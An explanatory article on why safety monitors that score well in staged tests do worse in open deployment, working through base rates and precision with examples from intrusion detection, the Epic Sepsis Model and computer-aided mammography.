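# Why safety monitors validated in staged tests do worse in open deployment

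## What a monitor's test score does and does not say

A safety monitor is a person, rule or model that watches for dangerous events and raises an alarm. For example, software warns nurses of sepsis, a safety driver watches over a self-driving car, and a classifier searches posts for hate speech. More recently, AI models have begun to monitor AI agents by reading their transcripts, which record each agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and tool results.

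In a staged test, evaluators select, enrich or construct the cases because dangerous ones can be rare. If one case in ten thousand is dangerous, an evaluator who took cases as they came would have to label a million to find a hundred dangerous ones. In open deployment, the monitor works on whatever cases arrive, in their natural proportions and with real consequences. Monitors that did well in staged tests have repeatedly done worse there. Part of the drop is arithmetic that evaluators can calculate before deployment. The rest depends on how they built the test and on what changes afterwards.

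### Sensitivity, false-positive rate and precision

Every case a monitor handles has one of four outcomes. The table gives the counts for a monitor that reads a million transcripts, 100 of them dangerous, and flags 99% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous transcripts (100) | Harmless transcripts (999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises an alarm | True alarms: 99 | False alarms: 9,999 |
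| Monitor stays silent | Misses: 1 | Correct silences: 989,901 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags, here 99 out of 100. The miss rate is the remainder, 1 in 100. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. Medical papers usually report its complement, specificity, which here is 99%. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are correct, here 99 out of 10,098, or about 1%.

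Sensitivity and the false-positive rate each use only one column of the table. Precision uses both columns, so it depends on how many cases are in each, which the evaluators choose in a staged test. On a test set of 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless transcripts, the same monitor would raise 990 true alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of 99%. This differs from the earlier result only because the mix of cases is different.

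The share of all cases that are truly dangerous is the base rate, or prevalence. It links the three measures:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all cases that are true alarms, and the denominator is the share that are alarms of any kind. For the monitor above, with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, the formula gives these results per million cases.

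| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

With high sensitivity, precision is about 50% when the false-positive rate equals the base rate. If 100 transcripts in a million are dangerous, reaching that precision requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times lower than 1%. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because at a 1% false-positive rate, catching all 100 dangerous transcripts instead of 99 would add only one true alarm to the existing 10,098 alarms.

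A small staged test cannot establish that a false-positive rate is that low. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless transcripts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms in a million transcripts, and its precision would be about 3%.

Most automated monitors produce a score for each case, and their operators choose the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate. A monitor's discrimination is how well its scores separate dangerous cases from harmless ones, regardless of the threshold. Researchers often summarize it as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen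 harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. Because the AUC does not depend on the base rate, it is useful for comparing monitors but a poor guide to what share of their alarms will be correct.

### From psychological tests to intrusion detection

Psychologists ran into this problem well before computer scientists. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, proposed that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that nobody could check this for most tests in the clinical literature, because the publications almost never gave base rates.

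Their standard is hard to meet when the condition is rare. The monitor in the example correctly classifies 99% of the transcripts it reads, but a rule that never raises an alarm would correctly classify 99.99% of them.

According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later paper in *Psychological Science*, Meehl and Rosen had noticed that their colleagues treated the probability of a sign given a diagnosis as if it were the probability of the diagnosis given the sign. In a monitor's terms, they read sensitivity as precision. The habit persists among doctors. Studies have repeatedly found that most physicians cannot calculate a positive predictive value, according to *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* (2023), and *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) found some neglect of base rates in many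 surgeons' answers to clinical scenarios. In one scenario, a patient has a 5% chance of a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. After a positive result from a scan with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity, the chance of a fracture is still only about 15%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people reason better about such problems when they are given counts of cases instead of conditional probabilities.

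Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the argument to systems that search network traffic or a computer's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined an installation with a few tens of workstations that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that flags every one of those records would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its sensitivity to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, but keeping perfect sensitivity and raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%.

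Axelsson said the numbers were assumptions, and the least certain ones concerned people. The imagined site had one security officer, who probably had other duties. No one had yet tested how many false alarms such an officer would tolerate, so Axelsson borrowed from research on power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. Burglars have long exploited this loss of trust. By the 1940s, security practitioners knew that the best time for an intruder to tackle an alarm system was during a building's working hours, when the staff were used to false alarms.

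Axelsson also calculated the probability that there is no intrusion when the detector stays silent. Because intrusions are so rare, that probability is close to 1 whatever the detector's sensitivity, and it would be about the same if the detector were switched off. Silence from a monitor of rare events is therefore very weak evidence that the monitor works. Twelve years later, Beznosov (2012) still taught Axelsson's two conclusions in the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*: that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognize attacks does, and that evaluators should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to find.

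### Artefacts in simulated traffic

Axelsson's calculations take sensitivity and the false-positive rate as given, but both have to be measured. The most ambitious attempt of the period shows how a staged test can get both wrong. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Real network traffic contains private email and passwords, so the laboratory simulated the traffic of an Air Force base and ran scripted attacks within it.

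McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed the published record of the exercise, mostly for 1998. The main worry was the harmless traffic. False alarms come only from harmless cases, so a test measures the false-positive rate properly only if its harmless cases set off a detector as often as real harmless cases do. McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had checked this. Real internet traffic is full of legitimate oddities, such as malformed fragments and sudden storms of packets from badly written software, but nothing in the record suggested that the simulation included them. McHugh also put the simulated traffic at only a few tens of kilobits per second for a base with supposedly hundreds of workstations, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500 kilobits per second.

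The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. The 1998 data contained 64 probes, in which an attacker looks for weak points, and 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain an administrator's powers. In the field, probes were by far the most common kind of attack. McHugh argued that an overall detection rate on such a mix was unlikely to match performance in practice. He left open whether all this had distorted the results ("Perhaps and perhaps not"). Scientists often work with contrived environments, but McHugh complained that the experimenters had not shown, as they needed to, that theirs did no harm.

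In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) wrote a detector so crude that, in their words, it "could not possibly work", and tested it on the 1999 data. It looks at one byte of the packet that opens a connection. During training it records which of the 256 possible values occur, and afterwards it raises an alarm at any new value, at most once a minute. The best version, which read the third byte of the sender's address, caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the official 1999 evaluation had caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with an allowance of 100 false alarms.

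Mahoney and Chan then mixed the simulated traffic with an equal duration of real traffic from a university department's server and ran the detector again. It raised no alarms and missed every attack, because unfamiliar addresses, which had signalled attacks in the simulation, belonged to ordinary visitors on the real web server. In the simulation's attack-free weeks, only 29 distinct outside addresses opened connections, and half of these appeared within the first 0.1% of the traffic. The real server had 24,924, more than half of which first appeared in the second half of the recording. Another artefact of the simulation was that attack packets often carried a counter value one lower than ordinary packets did, which Mahoney and Chan attributed to the use of separate physical machines for attacks and background traffic.

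The crude detector had passed a test that followed ordinary good practice. Mahoney and Chan chose the promising bytes using one set of weeks, then tested the detector on later weeks containing attacks it had not seen. Testing on new data did not prevent a misleading score, because the same simulation had produced that data too. Their comparison is limited because they recorded the real traffic from a single server, some years after the simulation. But they also ran five serious detectors on the mixed traffic, and these too caught fewer attacks than on the pure simulation, though they detected the attacks they did catch for reasons that made more sense.

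### Three kinds of shift

Even a carefully built test measures a monitor on only one set of cases, and the cases in deployment are different. Three kinds of difference matter, and they affect different parts of the precision formula.

A base-rate shift is a change in how common dangerous cases are, with the cases themselves unchanged. A home flu test works as well in July as in January, but in July far fewer people with a fever have flu, so a larger share of the positive results are wrong. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same, so anyone who knows the new base rate can calculate the new precision. Machine-learning researchers often call this label shift.

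An input shift, or covariate shift, is a change in what the cases look like. For example, if someone moves a smoke alarm from the bedroom to the kitchen, what counts as a fire stays the same, but steam and fumes from burnt toast raise the false-positive rate. The formula still applies, but with values that nobody has measured yet.

A concept shift occurs when the definition of a dangerous case changes, or when the signs of danger change. Suppose a barman has learned to ask for proof of age from anyone who looks under 18, and then the law raises the drinking age to 21. His customers are the same, but he now also needs to check those who look 18 to 20. The signs can also change while the rule stays the same. Clumsy spelling once gave away many fraudulent emails, but fluent fraudsters have made it a weaker clue.

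Moving from a staged test to open deployment almost always causes a base-rate shift, because the evaluators deliberately put a higher share of dangerous cases in the test. If they also wrote or simulated the cases, there is an input shift too, as there was with the DARPA traffic. Any of these shifts can also happen gradually after deployment, which is usually called drift.

### When an alarm is worth raising

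The monitor in the example has a precision of only 1%, but it narrows a million transcripts down to 10,098 and keeps 99 of the 100 dangerous ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous transcript and how bad it is to flag a harmless one.

Let p be the probability that a particular case is dangerous, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, since the alarm is wasted only if the case is harmless. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

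p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a reviewer's time costs $10 for each flagged transcript and a missed dangerous one does $10,000 of damage, an alarm is worth reading when its chance of being right is above 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. Alarms that are right 1% of the time are well above that threshold. If a miss costs only $500, the threshold rises to about 2% and the same alarms are not worth reading. Meehl and Rosen's standard counts correct decisions, which treats both mistakes as equally costly and puts the threshold at 50%, far too high for most dangers.

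The rule works only if p is the probability in deployment. A monitor that learned its probabilities from a test set in which half the transcripts are dangerous may give a transcript a 99% chance of being dangerous, which is odds of 99 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 transcripts in deployment is dangerous, those odds must be divided by 9,999, and the true chance is about 1%. An operator who applies the rule to the uncorrected figure will flag far too many transcripts.

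The rule also gives every false alarm the same weight, which fails when the alert load (the number of alarms people must handle in a given period) exceeds what they can manage. If the million transcripts arrive daily and each alarm takes ten minutes to check, 10,098 alarms a day would occupy about 210 full-time reviewers. A team of five can check 240. If they pick these at random, they will find two or three of the 99 dangerous transcripts that the monitor flagged. The monitor's sensitivity is still 99%, but the monitor and its reviewers together catch only 2% to 3% of the dangerous transcripts.

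### What "degrade" can mean

When people report that a monitor degraded in deployment, they may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different repair.

The monitor may have lost discrimination, meaning it separates dangerous from harmless cases less well than it used to. Input shift and concept shift can cause this, and so can fatigue when the monitor is a person. Retraining or replacing the monitor is then a sensible response.

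Precision may fall even when discrimination is unchanged, as it does in the worked example, from 99% to 1%. In that case the monitor itself does not need fixing. Its operators can raise the threshold and accept more misses, add a second check on the cases it flags, or decide that the alarms are worth reviewing.

Alternatively, the staged estimate may have been wrong from the start. Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector, for example, had no skill even before it was run on real traffic. In that case the test needs fixing, and a new monitor that passes the old test may be no better.

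A drop in precision does not show which of these has happened. If the example monitor's sensitivity fell from 99% to 80%, its precision would fall from 0.98% to 0.79%, a change that few reviewers would notice among ten thousand alarms. Misses would rise from 1 to 20, all among the cases that nobody reviews. Rerunning the staged test does not help, because an unaltered automated monitor gets the same score on the same cases regardless of what has changed in deployment. The evaluators need naturally occurring cases from more than one date, whose true status they have established. If sensitivity or the false-positive rate is worse than the test result from the first weeks, the most likely explanation is a flaw in the test. If both match the test result at first and worsen later, the monitor has lost discrimination. If both hold while precision stays low, the base rate is enough to explain it.

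## A sepsis alert used in hundreds of hospitals

Hospitals record what happened to each patient, so researchers can later check a monitor's alarms against the outcomes. They have done this many times for the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, and early antibiotics and fluids make survival more likely.

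Epic Systems makes the health records software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, and the sepsis model runs inside it. The first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted items from a patient's record. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the University of Michigan, explained in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is meant to be the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. Even if the scores were accurate, a patient who had just reached a threshold in that range would have only a 5% to 8% chance of developing sepsis in that time.

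Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). At that level, the model would score a septic patient higher than a non-septic one about four times in five.

Results for this version are now partly out of date. Epic released a redesigned model in 2022, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 healthcare organizations still used the original.

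### An independent test at Michigan

Singh's hospital had a license for the model but no independent evidence of its accuracy. In 2021, Singh and colleagues published a test of the model's stored scores for 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as septic if the patient met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By that standard, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63.

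At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) and missed 1,709 hospitalizations with sepsis. The other counts follow by subtraction.

| | Sepsis (2,552) | No sepsis (35,903) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The alert flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It also flagged 6,128 of the 35,903 patients without sepsis, a false-positive rate of 17%. Of the 6,971 patients flagged, 12% had sepsis (the alert's precision), so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports the same three results, giving the false-positive rate as a specificity of 83%.

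The low base rate explains only part of this poor performance. On a staged test with equal numbers of patients with and without sepsis, the model would have had a precision of 66%, but it would still have missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

Over the study period, the model flagged about 22 new patients a day, two or three of whom had sepsis. Doctors had often acted already. Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients, about four a week, had not received antibiotics within three hours of onset. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the sepsis patients the model missed also got timely antibiotics. That leaves roughly 680 patients who received neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the patients who most needed a warning, those who did not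 get timely antibiotics.

### Thresholds and the moment of onset

Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms for ward doctors and nurses. Epic also said that hospitals need to analyze and tune the model before they deploy it, and that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

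The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but lowered sensitivity below 33%, and it could not have improved the AUC.

Epic's argument about the 183 patients is stronger. They make up 2.6% of the flagged hospitalizations. If the alert would have led to earlier treatment for all of them, checking every flagged patient is worthwhile as long as overlooking one of the 183 does more harm than about 37 needless checks. Sepsis can be fatal, so that may well be true. But the calculation holds only if staff check the next patient as carefully after dozens of false alarms as they did at the start.

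The larger disagreement was about what the model should predict. Epic had identified septic patients from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing practices vary between hospitals and that clinicians miss sepsis. A model built this way learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognize and when. Singh criticized the definition as having little clinical meaning but did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

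A study that Epic cited in its defense fits this explanation. At Prisma Health in South Carolina, Cull and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.83 for the original model, at the top of Epic's range. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) notes that they also defined sepsis by diagnosis codes. Much of the drop in AUC from about 0.8 to 0.63 could have come from using a different definition of sepsis, even if the model had not become worse.

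### Harder patients

Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their definitions. Lyons and colleagues examined the original model at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. It performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The 2026 meta-analysis combined this study with two others, covering 922,754 cases in all, and found a pooled AUC of 0.65. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7%, which means that almost all the variation between the results reflected real differences rather than chance. A hospital could therefore learn little from the average about how the model would perform on its own wards.

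A change in the sepsis rate alone would not change the AUC, so the two are probably linked because hospitals with more sepsis also have sicker patients without sepsis. A patient with cancer or failing kidneys may have the same abnormal readings as a septic one, which makes the two harder to tell apart. This difference in the non-septic patients is an input shift that accompanies the base-rate shift.

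Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within a single health system when they tested Epic's revised model. Its AUC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency departments treat everything from sprained ankles to organ failure, so many of the comparisons between patients with and without sepsis are easy. They are harder in intensive care, where almost everyone is very ill.

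### Reading the clinicians' suspicion

Epic said the original model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did, according to TechTarget. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether it identified them before clinicians did at all. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For each one, they took the model's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

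| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before clinicians ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same model, hospital and sepsis criteria. Counting all the scores, including the many made after the patient became septic, would have produced a better AUC than Epic reported. With the strictest cut-off, the model did no better than chance, and its precision of 5% was about the same as the base rate.

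In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the formal criteria were met. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.) The model calculates its score from the patient's record, which includes these orders. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the score and trigger an alert about a patient who is already being treated. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer. The AUC fell furthest, to 0.53, when Kamran and colleagues discarded all scores after the first blood culture order, which doctors often place when they strongly suspect sepsis. Discarding only the scores after fluids had little effect (0.61).

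The Epic model's AUC may also have fallen because less information is available earlier in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record when clinicians first acted and 79 by the time the criteria were met. To separate this effect from leakage, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. On this rough comparison, the difficulty of predicting sepsis earlier could account for about 0.09 of the Epic model's fall of 0.15, leaving 0.06 for leakage. The results come from one hospital, and an order for a lactate test does not prove that a doctor suspected sepsis. Still, the model that ignored clinicians' orders did about as well as the commercial one before the criteria were met, and slightly better before treatment.

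### The surge of alerts in spring 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic changed hospitals' patients within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the original model's alerts at a threshold of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals had 953 alerts a day among 10,159 inpatients (9%). Three weeks after it, they had 1,363 alerts a day among 6,634 inpatients (21%).

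Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, which removed many of the healthier patients, but that alone cannot explain the surge. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only to 14%, and the number of alerts would have stayed at 953. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker, or whom the model at least scored as sicker.

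Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, when nurses reported more alerts than they could handle. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, called the alerts spurious and said the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fever, previously a sign of bacterial infection, was now often a sign of a virus. This concept shift came on top of the input shift from a sicker population. Singh, one of the letter's authors, chaired the committee that decided to switch the alerts off.

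Neither publication measured the alerts' accuracy during the surge, so calling them "spurious" was the hospital's judgment. Wong and colleagues pointed out that even accurate alerts might have been of limited use, because hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections. Staff were also short of time, and a 43% rise in alerts is a problem for a busy ward whatever share of them is correct.

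People who see too many alarms, most of them false, begin to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. The evidence for it at Michigan is indirect. Singh said that the study of 24 hospitals did not quantify alert fatigue, and the 2021 accuracy study used stored scores, not nurses' responses. But the alerts could create a lot of work. If staff had rechecked patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have had to make 109 checks to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation. Earlier research cited by Kamran and colleagues suggested a precision of about 60% as a reasonable balance between alert fatigue and better decisions, far above the original model's 12%.

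### The revised model

Epic's second version replaces the regression with a large set of small decision trees, and each hospital trains or adjusts it on its own past patients. It also uses a newer clinical definition of sepsis, called Sepsis-3, which combines organ dysfunction with a suspected infection. Wong and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 encounters at four health systems, starting when each one switched it on. The old version kept running silently, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new model and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own figure for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, falls within the range the study measured.

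The table gives the new model's results with the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of the septic patients.

| Health system | Base rate | AUC | False-positive rate | Precision | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% | 37 |
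| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% | 35 |

MetroHealth had the best AUC but lower precision than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds also support Epic's earlier point about local tuning. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its septic patients.

These results leave out some of the hardest cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour for patients who had no blood count yet, because such scores are unreliable. They therefore had to exclude patients who became septic in that hour, who made up 10% to 30% of septic patients depending on the site, with the highest share at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining septic patients there before onset means catching about 42% of all the site's septic patients.

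Precision also depends on how often staff act on the score. A hospital needs to follow up four to eight alerts to find one case if it treats an alert as a reason to watch a patient for the whole stay, but 21 to 35 if it wants to know who will become septic within 12 hours. A 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap. The revised model's AUC was 0.86 when each hospitalization counted once, but 0.62 when each prediction counted, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts, but Wong and colleagues (2026) found that precision stayed low.

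Clinicians could see the new model's alerts in that study, so the alerts may have influenced the outcomes. Under Sepsis-3, doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics establish a suspected infection. A false alert that prompted those orders could therefore lead to a recorded case of sepsis and count as a correct prediction. In the four-system study, sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that any such effect was small. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a 2024 study of the original version in two county emergency departments, has the same weakness, but it still found that the model performed poorly, with a specificity similar to that of random alerts.

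Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem with a silent trial, in which the revised model scored patients but nobody saw the scores. They ran it on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, between March and August 2024. The AUC was 0.89 with the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 with one based on Medicare's quality rules and 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition. The share of encounters that counted as sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error under Sepsis-3, the model caught 82% of septic patients with a precision of 11% and flagged 21% of all encounters. Precision did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

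Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test for leakage. Discarding scores after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made little or no difference, and they concluded that performance before treatment had not degraded significantly. But when they kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision averaged over all thresholds rose at the same time, so the mix of patients in the comparison had probably changed as well. Even 0.75 is far better than the original model's 0.47, though the hospitals and definitions differ.

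The revised model's staged results predicted its performance in deployment better than the original model's had. Epic and the outside researchers now used the same definition of sepsis, and each hospital had fitted the model to its own patients.

### Whether patients benefit

An accurate alert helps only if someone acts on it and the action improves the patient's outcome. For Epic's model, Dutta and colleagues cite only one study suggesting better outcomes, from Prisma Health. After Prisma Health turned on the alerts, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower than before. But a hospital looking harder for sepsis may also diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among patients recorded as having sepsis even if no one's treatment improves.

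Other sepsis systems have a better record. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model developed by Duke Health, on 205,005 encounters at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960, so a model can move to a new hospital without a large loss of discrimination. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a deep learning model from the University of California San Diego. It was designed to label a patient "indeterminate", instead of producing a score, when the data are missing, wrong or unlike its training data. A hospital with such a system in spring 2020 might have seen a rise in indeterminate patients, which would have been an early sign that the model no longer fitted its patients.

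The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) has some of the best evidence from live use. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it prospectively at several hospitals, in more than 590,000 encounters, and recorded whether clinicians responded to the alerts. When clinicians responded within three hours, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when an alert went unaddressed, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025). The comparison was not randomized, and patients whose alerts clinicians chose to answer quickly may have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival.

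## Computer-aided mammography, from reading studies to screening programmes

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Screening programmes offer mammograms to women without symptoms, and in the United States about five in every 1,000 screening examinations are followed by a breast cancer diagnosis within a year. If a radiologist sees something suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more images and sometimes a biopsy. A recall is like an alarm from a safety monitor, and in the United States most recalls are false alarms, because the woman does not have cancer.

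The first generation of computer-aided detection software marked suspicious spots on each image, and the radiologist decided whether any of them justified a recall. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the software in 1998 after promising early studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes the early studies as laboratory work that measured how often the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. In 2001, radiologists used the software for less than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, increased its payments for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

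### Two false recalls or 140

In an early reading study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, nineteen radiologists read 120 cases with and without CAD software. Thirty-one of the cases were interval cancers, meaning that doctors had originally passed the mammogram as normal but the woman developed cancer before her next screening. The software raised the radiologists' sensitivity from 32% to 42% and their false-positive rate from 17% to 24%.

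Across all their readings, the radiologists made 58 more correct recalls and 118 more false ones with the software, or about two false recalls for each additional cancer detected. The ratio was this low because a quarter of the cases were cancers. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, the same changes in sensitivity and false-positive rate produce about 140 false recalls for each additional cancer detected. This assumes the software would raise sensitivity in routine screening as much as it did in the study.

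### Before and after adoption

Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined the software's effect in ordinary practice. They studied 429,345 mammograms taken of 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002, and used cancer registries to identify the women diagnosed with cancer within a year. Seven of the facilities adopted the software during that period.

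| At the seven facilities | Before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| False-positive rate | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Precision | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because only 156 of the mammograms taken after adoption were from women with cancer. The rise in false positives was far too large to be due to chance. Biopsies increased by 20%. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports an estimate by Fenton and colleagues that for each additional woman diagnosed because of the software, 156 women had a false recall and 14 had an unnecessary biopsy. By the cost rule, using the software could still be worthwhile if finding the additional cancer did enough good.

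But some of the cancers may have been harmless, because ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, does not always become dangerous. Its share of the cancers found rose from 28% to 37%, probably because the software tended to mark the tiny calcium deposits that often accompany it.

Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it, after adjustment for differences in patients, radiologists and facilities. Radiologists using the software were apparently worse at telling cancers from harmless findings. If the software had only made them more willing to recall women, the effect would have been that of a lower threshold, with more false alarms, more cancers found and the same AUC.

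The facilities chose whether to adopt the software, so differences that Fenton and colleagues did not measure could explain part of the result. Before adopting it, the seven adopters recalled 10.1% of women, against 11.2% at the other facilities, and their rate might have risen towards the average anyway. But after adoption it reached 13.2%, well above the average.

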